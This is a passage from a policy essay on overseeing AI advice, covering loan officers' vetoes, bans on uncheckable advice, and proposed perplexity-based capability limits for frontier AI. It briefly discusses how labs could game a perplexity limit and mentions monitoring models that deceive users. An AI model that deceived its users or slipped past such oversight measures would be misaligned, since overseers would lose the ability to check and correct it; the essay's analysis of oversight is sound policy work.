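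A loan officer who signs off on advice she cannot check can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's mistakes. If she follows a bad recommendation, her employer can say that she had full authority to reject it, yet rejecting a good one means overruling a system that is right 95% of the time.

A veto may be worth keeping even when its holder can't judge the advice, because it gives the applicant a named person to complain to and preserves a way of stopping the system. The second reason is a good one. The officer may not be able to tell which of today's 60 recommendations are wrong, but she can stop following all of them when the vendor reports a fault or the system suddenly refuses everyone from one postcode. An organisation that had removed its staff and automated the whole process might take days to do the same.

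The argument from responsibility is less convincing. Blaming somebody who could not have acted better does not prevent the next mistake, and it gives the employer less reason to prevent it. It would make more sense to let the officer keep the power to stop the system, but to place responsibility for ordinary errors on whoever chose the system, set her workload and knew the error rate. The AI Act goes some way towards this by putting its duties on providers and deployers. In armed forces, it would mean examining the role of the headquarters that approved the targeting system as well as that of the commander who had five minutes to decide.

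### Barring uncheckable advice from some decisions

A legislature could also forbid people to rely on uncheckable advice in certain decisions. Two examples are the rule against self-learning systems in passenger screening and the proposal to stop AI from being the primary basis of a strike.

Such a ban can do harm. In the bank example, the system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the officer 800, so a ban would produce 150 more wrong decisions, and applicants would suffer for them. In medicine, the additional errors could kill patients. People who object to AI advice because of its errors also have to count the errors that humans would make without it.

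The case for barring the advice is much stronger when nobody can estimate its benefit and a mistake could be irreversible. The minister's strategy has no figure comparable to the bank's 950. If the strategy risks a war, 300 good recommendations on smaller disputes would not support a claim that the risk is acceptably low. Doing without the advice may still be a mistake, since ministers have started many wars without AI, but people can ask ministers for their reasons.

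A bar on advice that overseers cannot check need not exclude a system permanently. A bank could comply by giving its officers an hour and a good critic, where they now have ten minutes and a score. Legislators could also limit the rule to advice that harms someone. A benefits office might then follow uncheckable advice to grant a claim but not to refuse one. The office would pay some people who were not entitled, but nobody would lose an income because of a recommendation that no official could assess.

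A ban would be hard to enforce, particularly against the people at the top. An inspector can find out whether a bank has connected a scoring model to its loan software, but it is much harder to find out whether a minister asked a chatbot for advice and then presented the answer as their own idea.

### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

None of these measures limits how much more capable the adviser can be than the overseer. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested such limits for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing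 each threshold. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen if a lab exceeded it.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

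Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warned that a limit would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train models.

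The evidence supports Kaplan's point that loss leaves a lot out. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models. At a given perplexity, their capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

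Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that labs could game the measure. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler trick. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because it would gain time and because a flawed standard can be improved.

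Even a perfect measure of capability would not show whether a particular person can check a particular piece of advice. A loan officer with ten minutes may be unable to judge a simple scoring model far below any capability limit, but a mathematician with a proof checker can safely accept an argument from a system far beyond human ability. OpenAI has a more relevant idea, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But a laboratory might be able to detect a model deceiving its users and still not know whether its honest advice to a minister was good.
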